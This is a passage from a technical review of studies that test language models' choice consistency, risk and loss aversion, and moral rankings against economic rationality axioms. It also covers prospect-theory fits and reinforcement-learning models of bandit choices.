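| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the standard format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. When the prices were stated the other way round, it almost stopped responding to them in the risk task, where the rank correlation between relative price and relative quantity weakened from −0.984 to −0.053. People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller. Chen and colleagues drop choosers with a consistency index below 0.95 before estimating preferences, and made no estimates for GPT-3.5 in the two altered formats.

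The parameter estimates show why a high index needs careful reading. Among people, the weight on the first of the two goods (the better outcome, money today, money for oneself, meat) ranged from 0.513 to 0.735 across the four tasks. For GPT-3.5, all four weights lay between 0.501 and 0.512, and all four curvature parameters lay between 0.466 and 0.520. It would be odd for a chooser to trade meat against tomatoes in the same way as its own money against a stranger's. A much simpler rule, dividing the points in proportion to the two exchange rates in the prompt, gives nearly the same estimates. A chooser with equal weights and a square-root utility function would divide the points the same way, so the rule never violates GARP. If GPT-3.5 followed something like this rule, the estimates from the four tasks reflect a single habit of dividing points rather than four preferences.

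Later tests confirm that consistency depends on the set-up. In Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, the batch format lowered small models' scores. Personas made no difference in that study, but Wen (2025), whom Andrews cites, found that expert roles such as "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

Tak and colleagues tested models on the four axioms of expected-utility theory instead of on budgets. A chooser must be able to rank any two options (completeness), must rank them without cycles (transitivity), and must not change its ranking abruptly when probabilities change slightly (continuity). It must also keep its ranking of two lotteries when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third (independence). Across model families and sizes, models complied more often with thinking enabled. Without other instructions, they also tended to choose the option with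 the highest average payoff. This may explain much of their consistency, because anyone who calculates the averages correctly and picks the highest will satisfy all four axioms. Their consistency therefore tells us less about choices for which they have no formula.

### Token choice as random utility

Buchanan and Foster's study combines a consistency test with an estimate of preferences. It rests on the equivalence between token sampling and random utility, which they prove as follows. Give each token $i$ the utility

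$$U_i = u_i + \tau \varepsilon_i ,$$

where $u_i$ is its logit, $\tau$ is the sampling temperature and $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below $z$ is $\exp(-e^{-z})$. Token $i$ wins if $\varepsilon_j < \varepsilon_i + (u_i - u_j)/\tau$ for every other token $j$. For a fixed $\varepsilon_i$, the probability of this is a product of Gumbel probabilities. Averaging the product over all values of $\varepsilon_i$ gives

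$$P(i) = \frac{1}{\sum_j e^{(u_j - u_i)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}} ,$$

which is the softmax formula.

The equivalence is exact, but it holds for any network that samples from a softmax, including an untrained one. Within a single prompt, the logits always form a ranking because they are numbers. Whether the model has a preference depends on whether the values stay the same across prompts, which can only be determined from data.

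To estimate risk attitudes, Buchanan and Foster assume that an investment with expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, both in per cent, has the value

$$V = \mu - \beta R, \qquad R = \sigma^2 + \mu^2 .$$

The difference in logits between two investments should be $\kappa(\Delta\mu - \beta\Delta R)$, where $\kappa$ converts value into logits and a positive $\beta$ means risk aversion. For the seven open-weight models, the logits were corrected for option order, and their differences were regressed on $\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta R$. The slope on $\Delta\mu$ estimates $\kappa$, and dividing the slope on $\Delta R$ by the negative of the slope on $\Delta\mu$ estimates $\beta$.

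Buchanan and Foster presented each of the five closed models with 400 pairs in both orders, usually 20 times per order, and estimated the slopes by maximum likelihood. Temperature divides both slopes, so it cancels out of $\beta$. Estimates of risk aversion can therefore be compared across temperatures, unlike estimates of choice precision.

### Six checks on twelve models

Before estimating anything, Buchanan and Foster scored each model on six requirements, with 1 as a perfect score.

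| Check | Requirement | Range over twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All probability falls on the permitted letters | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical investments are equally likely choices | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | An investment with more return and less risk is the likelier choice | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Choices among three investments, two at a time, form no cycle | 0.857 to 1.000 |
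| Continuity | On the way from a worse investment to a better one there is a point of indifference | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | A clearly worse third option leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest transitivity score, which the paper gives as 0.957 in its text but 0.857 in its table of results. Four models scored a perfect 1.000. The models thus recognised clear improvements and rarely chose in cycles. When the options were identical, however, nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, which means that they nearly always picked the option in the same position. Gemma 4 had the lowest score when a dominated third option was added. Its score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds of choosing one of the original two investments over the other.

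Some of these scores are easier to earn than others. The transitivity score covers only triples in which the first two comparisons form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, so choosing between A and C by coin toss would score 0.5. Continuity is even easier, because the path starts at an investment the model ranks below the reference and ends at one it ranks above. Monotonicity requires only that the model be more likely to choose the better investment, by any margin.

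The two weak scores partly reflect how decisive a model is. Both indices depend on changes in logits, so a model with a large $\kappa$ loses more points for the same change in underlying value. Gemma 4 has the largest $\kappa$ (1.482) and the lowest score for irrelevant alternatives, and Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest $\kappa$ (0.039) and the highest score. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes both weaknesses. Their data also fit that explanation, but the differences in $\kappa$ make the ranking of models on these two checks hard to interpret.

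Position bias between identical investments costs the client nothing, but the bias also affects choices between different investments. Buchanan and Foster counted how often the open-weight models picked the same position after the options had swapped places. The models never did this in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was clearly better. They did it in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two investments were worth about the same on the estimated utility scale.

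Instability near indifference may matter a great deal to a client whose attitude to risk differs from the model's, even though the options are nearly equal by the model's own standard. It also affects the researcher's estimates of the model's tradeoffs. When only sampled choices are available, questions where the model almost always chooses the same option provide little information about those tradeoffs, so the estimates depend most on near-ties, where the order of the options can determine the choice.

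### Risk aversion, estimated and installed

The estimates of $\beta$ were all positive and ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, with the closed models between 0.004 and 0.007. Suppose a model must choose between an investment with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, and another with 12% and 40%. The second investment's $\mu$ is higher by 6 and its $R$ by 1,308, so a chooser prefers it if $\beta$ is below 6/1,308, or 0.0046. With their estimated parameters, Qwen 3 8B would pick the riskier investment 65% of the time and Ministral 3 8B about 30%.

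The equation explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logits. On randomly drawn pairs it explained only 48% to 71%, though $\beta$ changed little. The results worsened more when Buchanan and Foster changed the wording, repeating the estimates with a compact table and with neutral synonyms in the instructions.

| Estimated $\beta$ | Main wording | Compact table | Neutral synonyms |
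|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |

Ministral is the most risk-averse model only in the main wording. Llama 3.1 8B goes from strongly risk-averse to nearly risk-neutral when the same numbers appear in a table. The standard errors in the main wording are at most 0.0004 because they measure uncertainty only within that wording. The evidence for risk aversion in general is good, but the evidence for the ranking of models is much weaker.

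All of these results come from single-token answers without reasoning. In a small check, four of the open-weight models explained their reasoning before choosing. Llama 3.1 8B's $\beta$ fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050 and Ministral's from 0.0114 to 0.0065, while the other two became more risk-averse. In all four models, choices followed value more strictly, but the position effect also grew. The single-token estimates therefore don't describe how the same models behave when they reason.

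Buchanan and Foster also showed that a developer can train a model to have a chosen risk attitude. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which means that they trained it further to adjust its internal weights. For each training pair, they calculated the logit difference implied by the target $\beta$ and moved the model's own difference closer to it. One version had a nearly risk-neutral target of 0.0001 and the other a target of 0.0045. On pairs that neither version had seen, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They report that both targets fall inside the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors the targets fall just outside, though the differences are too small to matter in practice. They tested both versions only on the portfolio task used for training, so it is unclear whether the new attitude would carry over to insurance or medical decisions.

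### Moral choices and the danger of averaging

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested choices that, unlike investments, don't come with numbers a model can combine. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, pairs of short stories in which someone violates a moral principle, and asked them to pick the worse violation. Each set of stories covered seven principles, which gave 21 pairs. Each model received 12 sets, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders, for a total of 60 sets. Like Buchanan and Foster, they measured the choices with first-token probabilities, without letting the models reason first.

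In 36 of the 60 sets, the likelier choices in all 21 pairs fitted a single ranking. Coin tosses would produce a ranking in only about one set in 400. But the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 in every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Reversing the order of the stories changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. A different choice in one of the 21 pairs is enough to count as a change, but some changes were large. In one set, the violation that Grok had ranked worst fell to sixth of seven.

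Averaging hid these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over the 12 sets, four of the five models had a clean ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for three of these four models, the averaged ranking didn't match any of the individual sets.

| Probability of choosing | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
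| B over C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| A over C | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

Set 1 contains the cycle A over B, B over C, and C over A. Set 2 contains the reverse cycle. The averages rank A first, B second and C third, an order that appears in neither set.

Buchanan and Foster's near-perfect transitivity scores describe preferences corrected for option order, not the answers a user gets by asking once. The correction works if position adds the same amount to every comparison, but their maps of the position effect show that for several models it varies with the options' return and risk. A careful study therefore tests consistency in each order before combining them, and reports the separate and combined results.

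### What a consistent chooser can still get wrong

A model can choose consistently in pursuit of any goal. Buchanan and Foster's two fine-tuned models passed most of the six checks with high scores, yet they would build very different portfolios, and a client could not tell from the scores which model suits them. Andrews points out that a model can satisfy every axiom of expected utility with terrible beliefs and aims. He cites the finding in *Utility Engineering* that larger models mostly satisfy such axioms but sometimes have unappealing goals, and adds that later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial incoherence in the same kind of preferences.

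Consistency is also weak evidence about how a model reaches its choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* tests whether worms' food choices satisfy GARP, and stresses that passing this test neither requires nor demonstrates reasoning. Wasson and colleagues treat transitivity as necessary but not sufficient for weighing moral values, because a process with no moral content could also rank options transitively.

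A failed test is easier to interpret, but the researcher still has to find out why the choices were inconsistent. If the contradictions all involve options of nearly equal value, a fitted model with a choice-precision parameter may describe the behaviour well. If they depend on position or wording, the choices reflect the prompt as much as the language model's preferences, and a single estimate of its risk aversion would be misleading.

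### Consistency as a training signal

These tests need no answer key because they compare a model's answers only with each other. Andrews proposes using them in training as well as in evaluation. A program would generate budget problems, the model would answer them, and training would penalise the distance between the efficiency index and 1.

The same approach works for probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain at 50%. These probabilities imply a fair price of 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Buying both tickets would cost $1.10 and return exactly $1, a sure loss of 10 cents. The size of the sure loss can serve as the penalty. A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti shows that the stated probabilities are coherent if and only if they allow no sure loss.

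A penalty of this kind doesn't distinguish good preferences from empty ones. A model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods gets a perfect efficiency index, whatever the goods are. Andrews therefore presents the penalties as a complement to other training signals. Aguiar and Kashaev raise the practical objections that the penalty may interfere with training in unexpected ways, that someone has to decide how much weight it gets, and that the index is sensitive to the design of the test.

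Their alternative is to train a model on consistent choices. They generated purchases for 50,000 artificial consumers, all of whom satisfied GARP, and used them to fine-tune Chronos-2, which is a time-series forecasting model, not a language model. The model then predicted the later choices of the 154 people in the 50-round experiment. Fine-tuning reduced its errors by 31% for the next choice and by 17% to 18% over the next 5, 10 and 15 choices, although most of those people violated GARP.

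For language models, the closest evidence comes from Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning. When they trained the nearly risk-neutral version mainly to match its target $\beta$, its score for irrelevant alternatives was 0.355. They then added penalties for position effects, cycles and sensitivity to a dominated option, used more training data and changed the logit scale, and the score rose to 0.948. In the more risk-averse version, the same score rose from 0.587 to 0.800, but the transitivity score fell from 0.999 to 0.958.

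## Estimating attitudes to risk and loss

Buchanan and Foster summarised each model's attitude to risk in a single number, which can't show why a model turns a gamble down. The model may place little value on extra money, give losses extra weight, or treat the stated odds as higher or lower than they are. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe human choice, has a separate parameter for each of these. Researchers have fitted it to many language models and disagree about whether it describes them.

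### The equations

Prospect theory modifies expected-utility theory, in which a lottery is worth the average utility of its outcomes:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\,u(x_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$. A common utility function for amounts won is $u(x) = x^{\alpha}$. If the curvature $\alpha$ is below 1, each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the chooser prefers a sure amount to a lottery with the same average payoff.

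Prospect theory values gains and losses relative to a reference point, usually the status quo, and multiplies the value of losses by a loss-aversion parameter $\lambda$:

$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

It also replaces each probability with a decision weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

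With $\gamma = 1$, the weights equal the probabilities. With $\gamma = 0.7$, a 10% chance counts as 17% and a 90% chance as 78%. A lottery with one gain $x$ and one loss $y$ has the value $V = w(p)\,v(x) + w(1-p)\,v(y)$. If both outcomes are gains or both are losses, the less extreme one usually gets the remaining weight, $1 - w(p)$. The softmax choice rule, with choice precision $\beta$, turns the difference in value between two options into a choice probability.

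Suppose a model can accept or decline an even chance of winning 100 or losing 50. The average payoff is 25, so a model that maximises expected payoff would accept. Assume a curvature of 0.88, undistorted probabilities and a choice precision of 0.1. The gain is worth $100^{0.88} = 57.54$, and the loss is worth $50^{0.88} = 31.27$ before adjusting for loss aversion.

| Loss aversion | Value of the gamble | Probability of accepting |
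|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 0.5 × 57.54 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 31.27 = −6.4 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.5 × 57.54 − 0.5 × 31.27 = 13.1 | 0.79 |

The values 0.88 and 2.25 are the classic human estimates, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992.

The curvature alone also predicts that this preference reverses between gains and losses. A sure gain of 50 is worth 31.27 and an even chance of gaining 100 is worth 28.77, so the chooser takes the sure gain. If both are losses, the values become negative and the chooser prefers the gamble. Loss aversion doesn't affect this reversal, because it multiplies both values by the same factor.

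### From lotteries to estimates

Estimating the parameters requires lotteries in which they affect choices differently. Lotteries over gains with varied probabilities provide information about curvature and probability weighting. Loss aversion has no effect on choices between gains, and in choices between losses researchers can't distinguish it from choice precision, so estimating it requires mixed lotteries, which combine a gain with a loss. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses separate sets of gain, loss and mixed lotteries. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, used 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed for a study in Vietnam. Two series of pairs target curvature and probability weighting, and a third targets loss aversion.

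Estimating loss aversion and choice precision separately requires several mixed gambles with different losses. With only one gamble, an acceptance rate of 0.35 in the example fits a loss aversion of 2.25 with a precision of 0.1, but also a loss aversion of 2.05 with a precision of 0.2. When the loss varies, loss aversion determines the point at which the chooser switches from mostly accepting to mostly refusing, and precision determines how abrupt the switch is. If the possible win is 100, the switch comes at a loss of about 40 for a loss aversion of 2.25, and at a loss of 100 for a loss aversion of 1.

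The researcher then puts each question to the model many times (256 in the study by Wang, Lin and colleagues) and has a program search for the parameters that make the observed answers most likely. Some researchers instead minimise the squared difference between predicted and observed choice shares. Either search can get stuck on a poor solution, so it should be repeated from many starting points. To measure uncertainty, the program resamples the answers or simulates new ones from the fitted model, repeats the fit each time, and records how much the estimates vary.

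Loss aversion can also be estimated without a search. In *Mimicry without understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih offered models an even chance of winning 6 dollars or losing an amount that rose in one-dollar steps. If a model accepts a loss of 4 and rejects a loss of 5, its loss aversion lies between 6/4 and 6/5, and they use the midpoint, 1.35. This method assumes that the model values money linearly and does not distort probabilities. It is also coarse, because a model that accepts every gamble with a positive average and rejects the one with equal gains and losses scores 1.10 even if it gives losses no extra weight.

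Another approach is to estimate the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the model treats as equal to the lottery. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) offered a 30% chance of 200 dollars and a 70% chance of 100, alongside seven sure amounts between 100 and 200. They recorded where the answers switched from accepting the sure amount to rejecting it. An expected-payoff maximiser accepts 141.42 and rejects 125.99, because the lottery's average is 130. They then chose the parameters that best predicted the observed switching points. Their published equation gives the lottery's value, which anyone reusing the method should convert back into dollars before comparing it with a sure amount.

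Their results also show that a model's description of a person may not match the choices it makes on that person's behalf. Llama3-8B-Instruct labelled 94.5% of female personas and 24.5% of male personas as risk-averse. When it chose between lotteries and sure amounts in the role of those personas, its average loss aversion was almost the same for both groups (0.49 and 0.52).

### Reasoning and conversational models

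*Mind the (DH) Gap!*, published by Luise Ge, Yongyan Zhang and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of language models with both people and a rational benchmark. They tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States on three base pairs of lotteries that resemble classic stimuli without copying them.

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
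| 1 | 100 with probability 0.33 | 96 with probability 0.34 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 5,000 with probability 0.80 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 7 with probability 0.10 | 4 with probability 0.20 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

In the loss frame, every payoff became a loss, so the better option in each pair became the worse one. The prompt either stated the odds or showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik also swapped the order of the options and asked for no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a brief mathematical one. They asked each model the resulting 324 questions ten times each, at a temperature of 1.

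For every question, they calculated the share of answers in which each chooser picked a given option, then correlated these shares between choosers. A correlation near 1 means that two choosers' shares rise and fall together from question to question.

The seven frontier models fell into two groups. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-payoff maximiser. The conversational models GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 had correlations below 0.5 with it. Correlations within each group were above 0.8, and correlations between groups were typically 0.6 or lower. The split also appeared among the open-weight models and remained when the opening words of the prompt were changed.

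Neither the conversational models nor the reasoning models behaved much like people, and the reasoning models were further from people. The highest correlation between a frontier model and the human sample was 0.42, for Claude Haiku. The human sample's correlation with the expected-payoff maximiser was only 0.14. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik attribute this to their choice of lotteries, which emphasise situations where people don't maximise expected payoff. Because the study used three base pairs of lotteries, these correlations can't serve as general measures of how human or how rational a model is.

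The conversational models' inconsistency did not closely resemble people's. The order of the options strongly affected these models' choices but had almost no effect on the reasoning models' choices, and people were much closer to the reasoning models. Switching between gains and losses also changed people's choices less than it changed the conversational models' choices.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik also fitted prospect theory to the choices. None of their lotteries mixed a gain with a loss, so they replaced loss aversion in their main equation with separate choice precisions for gains and losses. When the odds were stated, people and GPT-5.1 had the same curvature (0.87) and almost the same probability weighting (0.79 and 0.81). But GPT-5.1's precision was far higher, at 1,000 for gains, the highest value the fit allowed, and 802 for losses. The human sample's was 96 for gains and 0.01 for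 losses, and the figure for losses amounts to random choice. However, the fit treats 360 people as one chooser, so the sample would look random if half of them firmly preferred one loss and half the other, even though each person chose consistently.

These parameter estimates are unreliable. When Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik fitted the standard equation to the same human choices, they got a curvature of 0.04 and a loss aversion of 66, with the same mean squared error. The questions with stated odds contain only six different lottery choices, which is very few for estimating four parameters. The 95% interval for people's curvature runs from 0.32 to 3.59, and the interval for GPT-5.1's curvature, 1.28 to 1.35, doesn't contain the estimate itself. The split between the two groups of models is much better supported, because it is visible in the choices themselves.

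### Stated odds and observed outcomes

When making choices, people tend to give rare outcomes too much weight if they read a description of the odds and too little if they learn the odds from experience. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik call their version of this difference the description-history gap, because the language models they tested read a record of outcomes instead of trying the options themselves.

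When a history of outcomes replaced the stated odds, every frontier model's choices moved closer to people's and further from those of the expected-payoff maximiser. The shift was modest for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. People's choices became more like the maximiser's, which accounts for part of the convergence between models and people. Most open-weight reasoning models also showed large gaps between the two conditions, so reasoning models are not generally robust to this change.

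Part of the gap may reflect difficulty with arithmetic. A model needs two multiplications to compare the averages when the odds are stated, but with a history it has to count or sum as many as 100 payoffs per option, which is hard to do in a one-letter reply. The length of the text was probably not the obstacle, because many models chose more rationally with 100 past payoffs than with 20.

Short histories can also mislead. A payoff with a probability of 0.1 never appears in about 12% of 20-play histories. In the first pair, the true averages differ by only 0.36. If the two histories are independent, the worse option has the higher recorded average almost half the time, even over 100 plays. Researchers who use histories should state whether the benchmark is based on the true odds or the recorded averages, because a model that correctly averages an unrepresentative history would look irrational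 if judged by the true odds.

### Where the split comes from

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared related open-weight models to find out which part of training separates conversational models from reasoning models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaved like a reasoning model. When the odds were stated, the correlation between the fitted model's predictions and the actual choices was 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.00 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B differed in the same way. They conclude that training for mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups.

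The developer of Olmo 3 releases versions from intermediate stages of training. The first stage trains the model on example answers, the second on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the third with rewards for answers that a program can check. When the odds were stated, the choices of the thinking version of Olmo-3-7B already matched its fitted equation almost perfectly after the first stage. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found no systematic effect of the later stages and suggest that the split arises in the first.

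Two details in their data complicate this account. With histories, the thinking version's choice precision for gains rose from 22 after the first stage to 1,000 after the second, so a later stage seems to have mattered there. The conversational version of Olmo-3-7B started from the thinking version's first-stage weights, so it ended up in the conversational group despite having received the reasoning training.

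One possible explanation is that a model has to work through the numbers before it answers, and that knowing how is not enough. The paired models differ in both respects, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would use a single set of weights with reasoning switched on and off.

### The dispute over prospect theory

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, ran such a comparison with Claude Sonnet 4 and three other models, and reached a different conclusion about reasoning. Each story offered a sure 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, or a 25% chance of 2 points, so every option was worth 0.5 points on average. One version of each story described the points as gains, and the other described them as prevented losses. Prospect theory predicts more gambling in the loss version.

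| Story | Choice | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | Riskiest option | 0.8% | 85.6% |
| Maritime crisis | Middle option | 45.4% | 75.0% |
| Business merger | Safe option | 62.4% | 65.6% |
| Career change | Safe option | 41.6% | 87.2% |

The results for the first two stories fit the prediction, the merger story shows almost no effect, and the career story shows the opposite of the prediction. Payne concludes that prospect theory emerges in language models but that the context determines its strength and direction. The models with extended reasoning, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking, were not consistently more or less susceptible to the effect than the others.

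Payne's strongest result has a simpler explanation. In the loss version of the championship story, the team trails by 15 points with two minutes left, while in the gain version the score is tied. A coach who cares only about winning would play safe when tied and gamble when far behind, whatever the shape of the value curve. GPT-4o gave roughly this reason when it chose the gamble.

Payne also gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in mathematical notation. The models called the options equivalent in 396 of 400 answers, and when he required a choice, they always took the sure option in both versions. He infers that the framing effect comes from language. But in the answers he quotes, the models treat a linear value function as part of the problem. If the prompt supplied that function, indifference was the correct answer, and the test could not have revealed the models' own attitude to risk.

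Wang, Lin and colleagues fitted parameters, which Payne did not, and found that loss aversion ranged from 0.01 (Qwen2.5-7B) to 4.00 (GPT-5-Mini) across seven models, compared with 2.63 for people in the original study. Two of the seven models failed the researchers' minimum standards for fit. Passing did not guarantee a sensible estimate, since Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-Mini both passed.

Wang, Lin and colleagues then replaced the numerical probabilities with words. To learn what "likely" means to a model, they had it choose between a prize with a known probability and the same prize with a "likely" chance, and looked for the probability at which it chose each equally often. They did this for 14 expressions, and the models ranked them in much the same order. When they put the matched words into the original lotteries, curvature stayed fairly stable for most models, but loss aversion and probability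 weighting shifted considerably. Some of the shift could come from the approximate matching, since they used the closest available pair of expressions and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, got much steadier results. They gave nine models even-chance gambles over sums from £0.20 to £12. In the mixed gambles, seven of the models had loss aversion estimates between 1.03 and 1.19. The other two models made the least orderly choices. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest estimate, 1.59, but none of the equations based on money fitted its choices well. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest, 0.88, and it took the gamble more than half the time even when the sure option was worth more than the gamble's average payoff.

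Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how a gain or loss would feel. When rating each outcome in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, the opposite of loss aversion. This asymmetry largely disappeared in the models' choices. Researchers therefore can't substitute such ratings for choices between lotteries.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in whether a model could find the answer by calculating.

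| Study | Choices | Could calculation settle them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Stories with three options | No, the averages were equal | Framing effects that depend on the story |
| *Mind the (DH) Gap!* | Gains only or losses only | Yes | Reasoning models close to the expected-payoff maximiser |
| Wang, Lin and colleagues | 35 lottery pairs, some mixed | Reasoning off or calculation forbidden | Loss aversion from 0.01 to 4.00 |
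| Marks and Vollberg | Even-chance gambles, a third of them mixed | Yes, except for ties | Loss aversion from 0.88 to 1.59 |
| Liu and colleagues | Lotteries against sure amounts | The prompt stated the average | Loss aversion from 0.37 to 1.06 |

This difference could explain much of the conflict. A model that compares averages will look loss-neutral whenever the averages differ. When they are equal, it has to choose in some other way, and the story can influence the choice. Reasoning would therefore separate models in Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik's task but not in Payne's. In Payne's task, o3 calculated the averages in about 85% of its answers to the military stories and still responded to the framing. Wang, Lin and colleagues prevented such calculation because they wanted quick, intuitive choices, and they got the least stable estimates. No study has varied only this factor, so the explanation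 remains untested.

Ties also affect how to interpret a loss aversion estimate slightly above 1. In a second task by Marks and Vollberg, based on share trading, three sets of nearly deterministic choices produced an estimate of 1.106. The models in those sets never took a gamble whose gain equalled its loss, and any loss aversion slightly above 1 would produce those refusals. Marks and Vollberg decline to interpret these estimates. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's score of 1.09 in Yechiam and Tarabeih's study, because a payoff maximiser that declines even bets would score 1.10.

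Wang, Lin and colleagues also use a different choice rule, which has no precision parameter. This amounts to fixing $\beta$ at 1. If a model chooses more or less decisively than this implies, the fitting program can only improve the fit by changing the curvature, loss aversion or probability weighting. Some of their extreme values may therefore reflect how decisively the model chooses.

*Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares four OpenAI models with 747 people, and adds parameters for a tendency to take or avoid gambles regardless of their value. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, loss aversion fell and choice precision rose. GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people did, but with lower loss aversion and higher precision, so comparing only gambling rates would have missed these differences. These models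 are now old, but the trend is a reason not to combine estimates from different model generations.

Estimates of human loss aversion are uncertain too. Yechiam and Tarabeih cite one meta-analysis of 150 studies with a mean of 1.96 and another of 17 studies with a mean of 1.31. A reanalysis of the first, restricted to lotteries with gains and losses of equal size and no ordering, gave 1.07. Whether a model with an estimate of 1.1 differs from people therefore depends on which human studies the researcher uses and how closely their lotteries match those given to the model.

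Yechiam and Tarabeih used these three papers in an experiment. GPT-4o's loss aversion was 1.79 after it read the abstract that reports 1.96, and 1.04 after it read the one that reports 1.07. The prompt told the model to answer using only the information provided, so the difference partly reflects instruction-following. In another experiment, they left out that instruction and described how participants in an invented study had chosen. Qwen2.5-72B's loss aversion was 1.74 when those participants were loss-averse and about 0.93 when they sought gains. Changing the size of the invented study from 43 to 10,583 participants made almost no difference.

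## Fitting learning models to choices with feedback

In the previous section, the chooser was given either the odds of each lottery or a record of its payoffs. In a bandit task, the chooser has to produce that record by repeatedly choosing among slot machines. It sees a machine's payoffs only when it plays that machine, so if it wrongly gives up on one early, it may never see the payoffs that would correct the mistake. A model fitted to these choices therefore combines an equation for learning from rewards with a choice rule, usually softmax.

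### A bandit task in a prompt

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, told a language model that it would visit four casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two slot machines, labelled with random letters, that paid either 50 cents or nothing. In the prompt, they listed the results of all earlier visits, one per line, and asked the model which machine to play next. A program then drew the reward, added it to the list and sent the longer prompt. By the last visit, the list had 95 lines.

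The standard equation for learning from such rewards is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

$$V_{t+1}(a) = V_t(a) + \alpha\,\bigl(r_t - V_t(a)\bigr)$$

Here $V_t(a)$ is the estimated value of the chosen option $a$ on trial $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward. The difference in brackets is the surprise, or prediction error. The learning rate $\alpha$ is the share of this error that the equation adds to the estimate. In the simplest version, the unchosen option keeps its old value.

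Suppose the estimate starts at 0.5 and the machine pays 1 and then 0. With a learning rate of 0.25, the first surprise is 0.5 and the estimate rises to 0.625. The second surprise is −0.625 and the estimate falls to 0.47.

Over many trials, the rule makes the estimate a weighted average of past rewards. With a learning rate of 0.25, the latest reward has a weight of 0.25, the one before it 0.19, and the one before that 0.14. A chooser with a high learning rate therefore relies mostly on recent results.

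To fit the rule, a program goes through the transcript trial by trial, updating the values after each reward and calculating the probability of the language model's next choice. It then looks for the learning rate and choice precision that make the observed choices most likely. The two parameters can be hard to estimate separately in short runs. If both machines start at the same value, a learning rate of 0.2 with a choice precision of 10 gives the same probabilities for the second choice as a learning rate of 0.4 with a choice precision of 5.

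### Extensions of the basic rule

Researchers add terms to the two equations to capture habits that the basic rule leaves out.

| Extension | Change to the equations |
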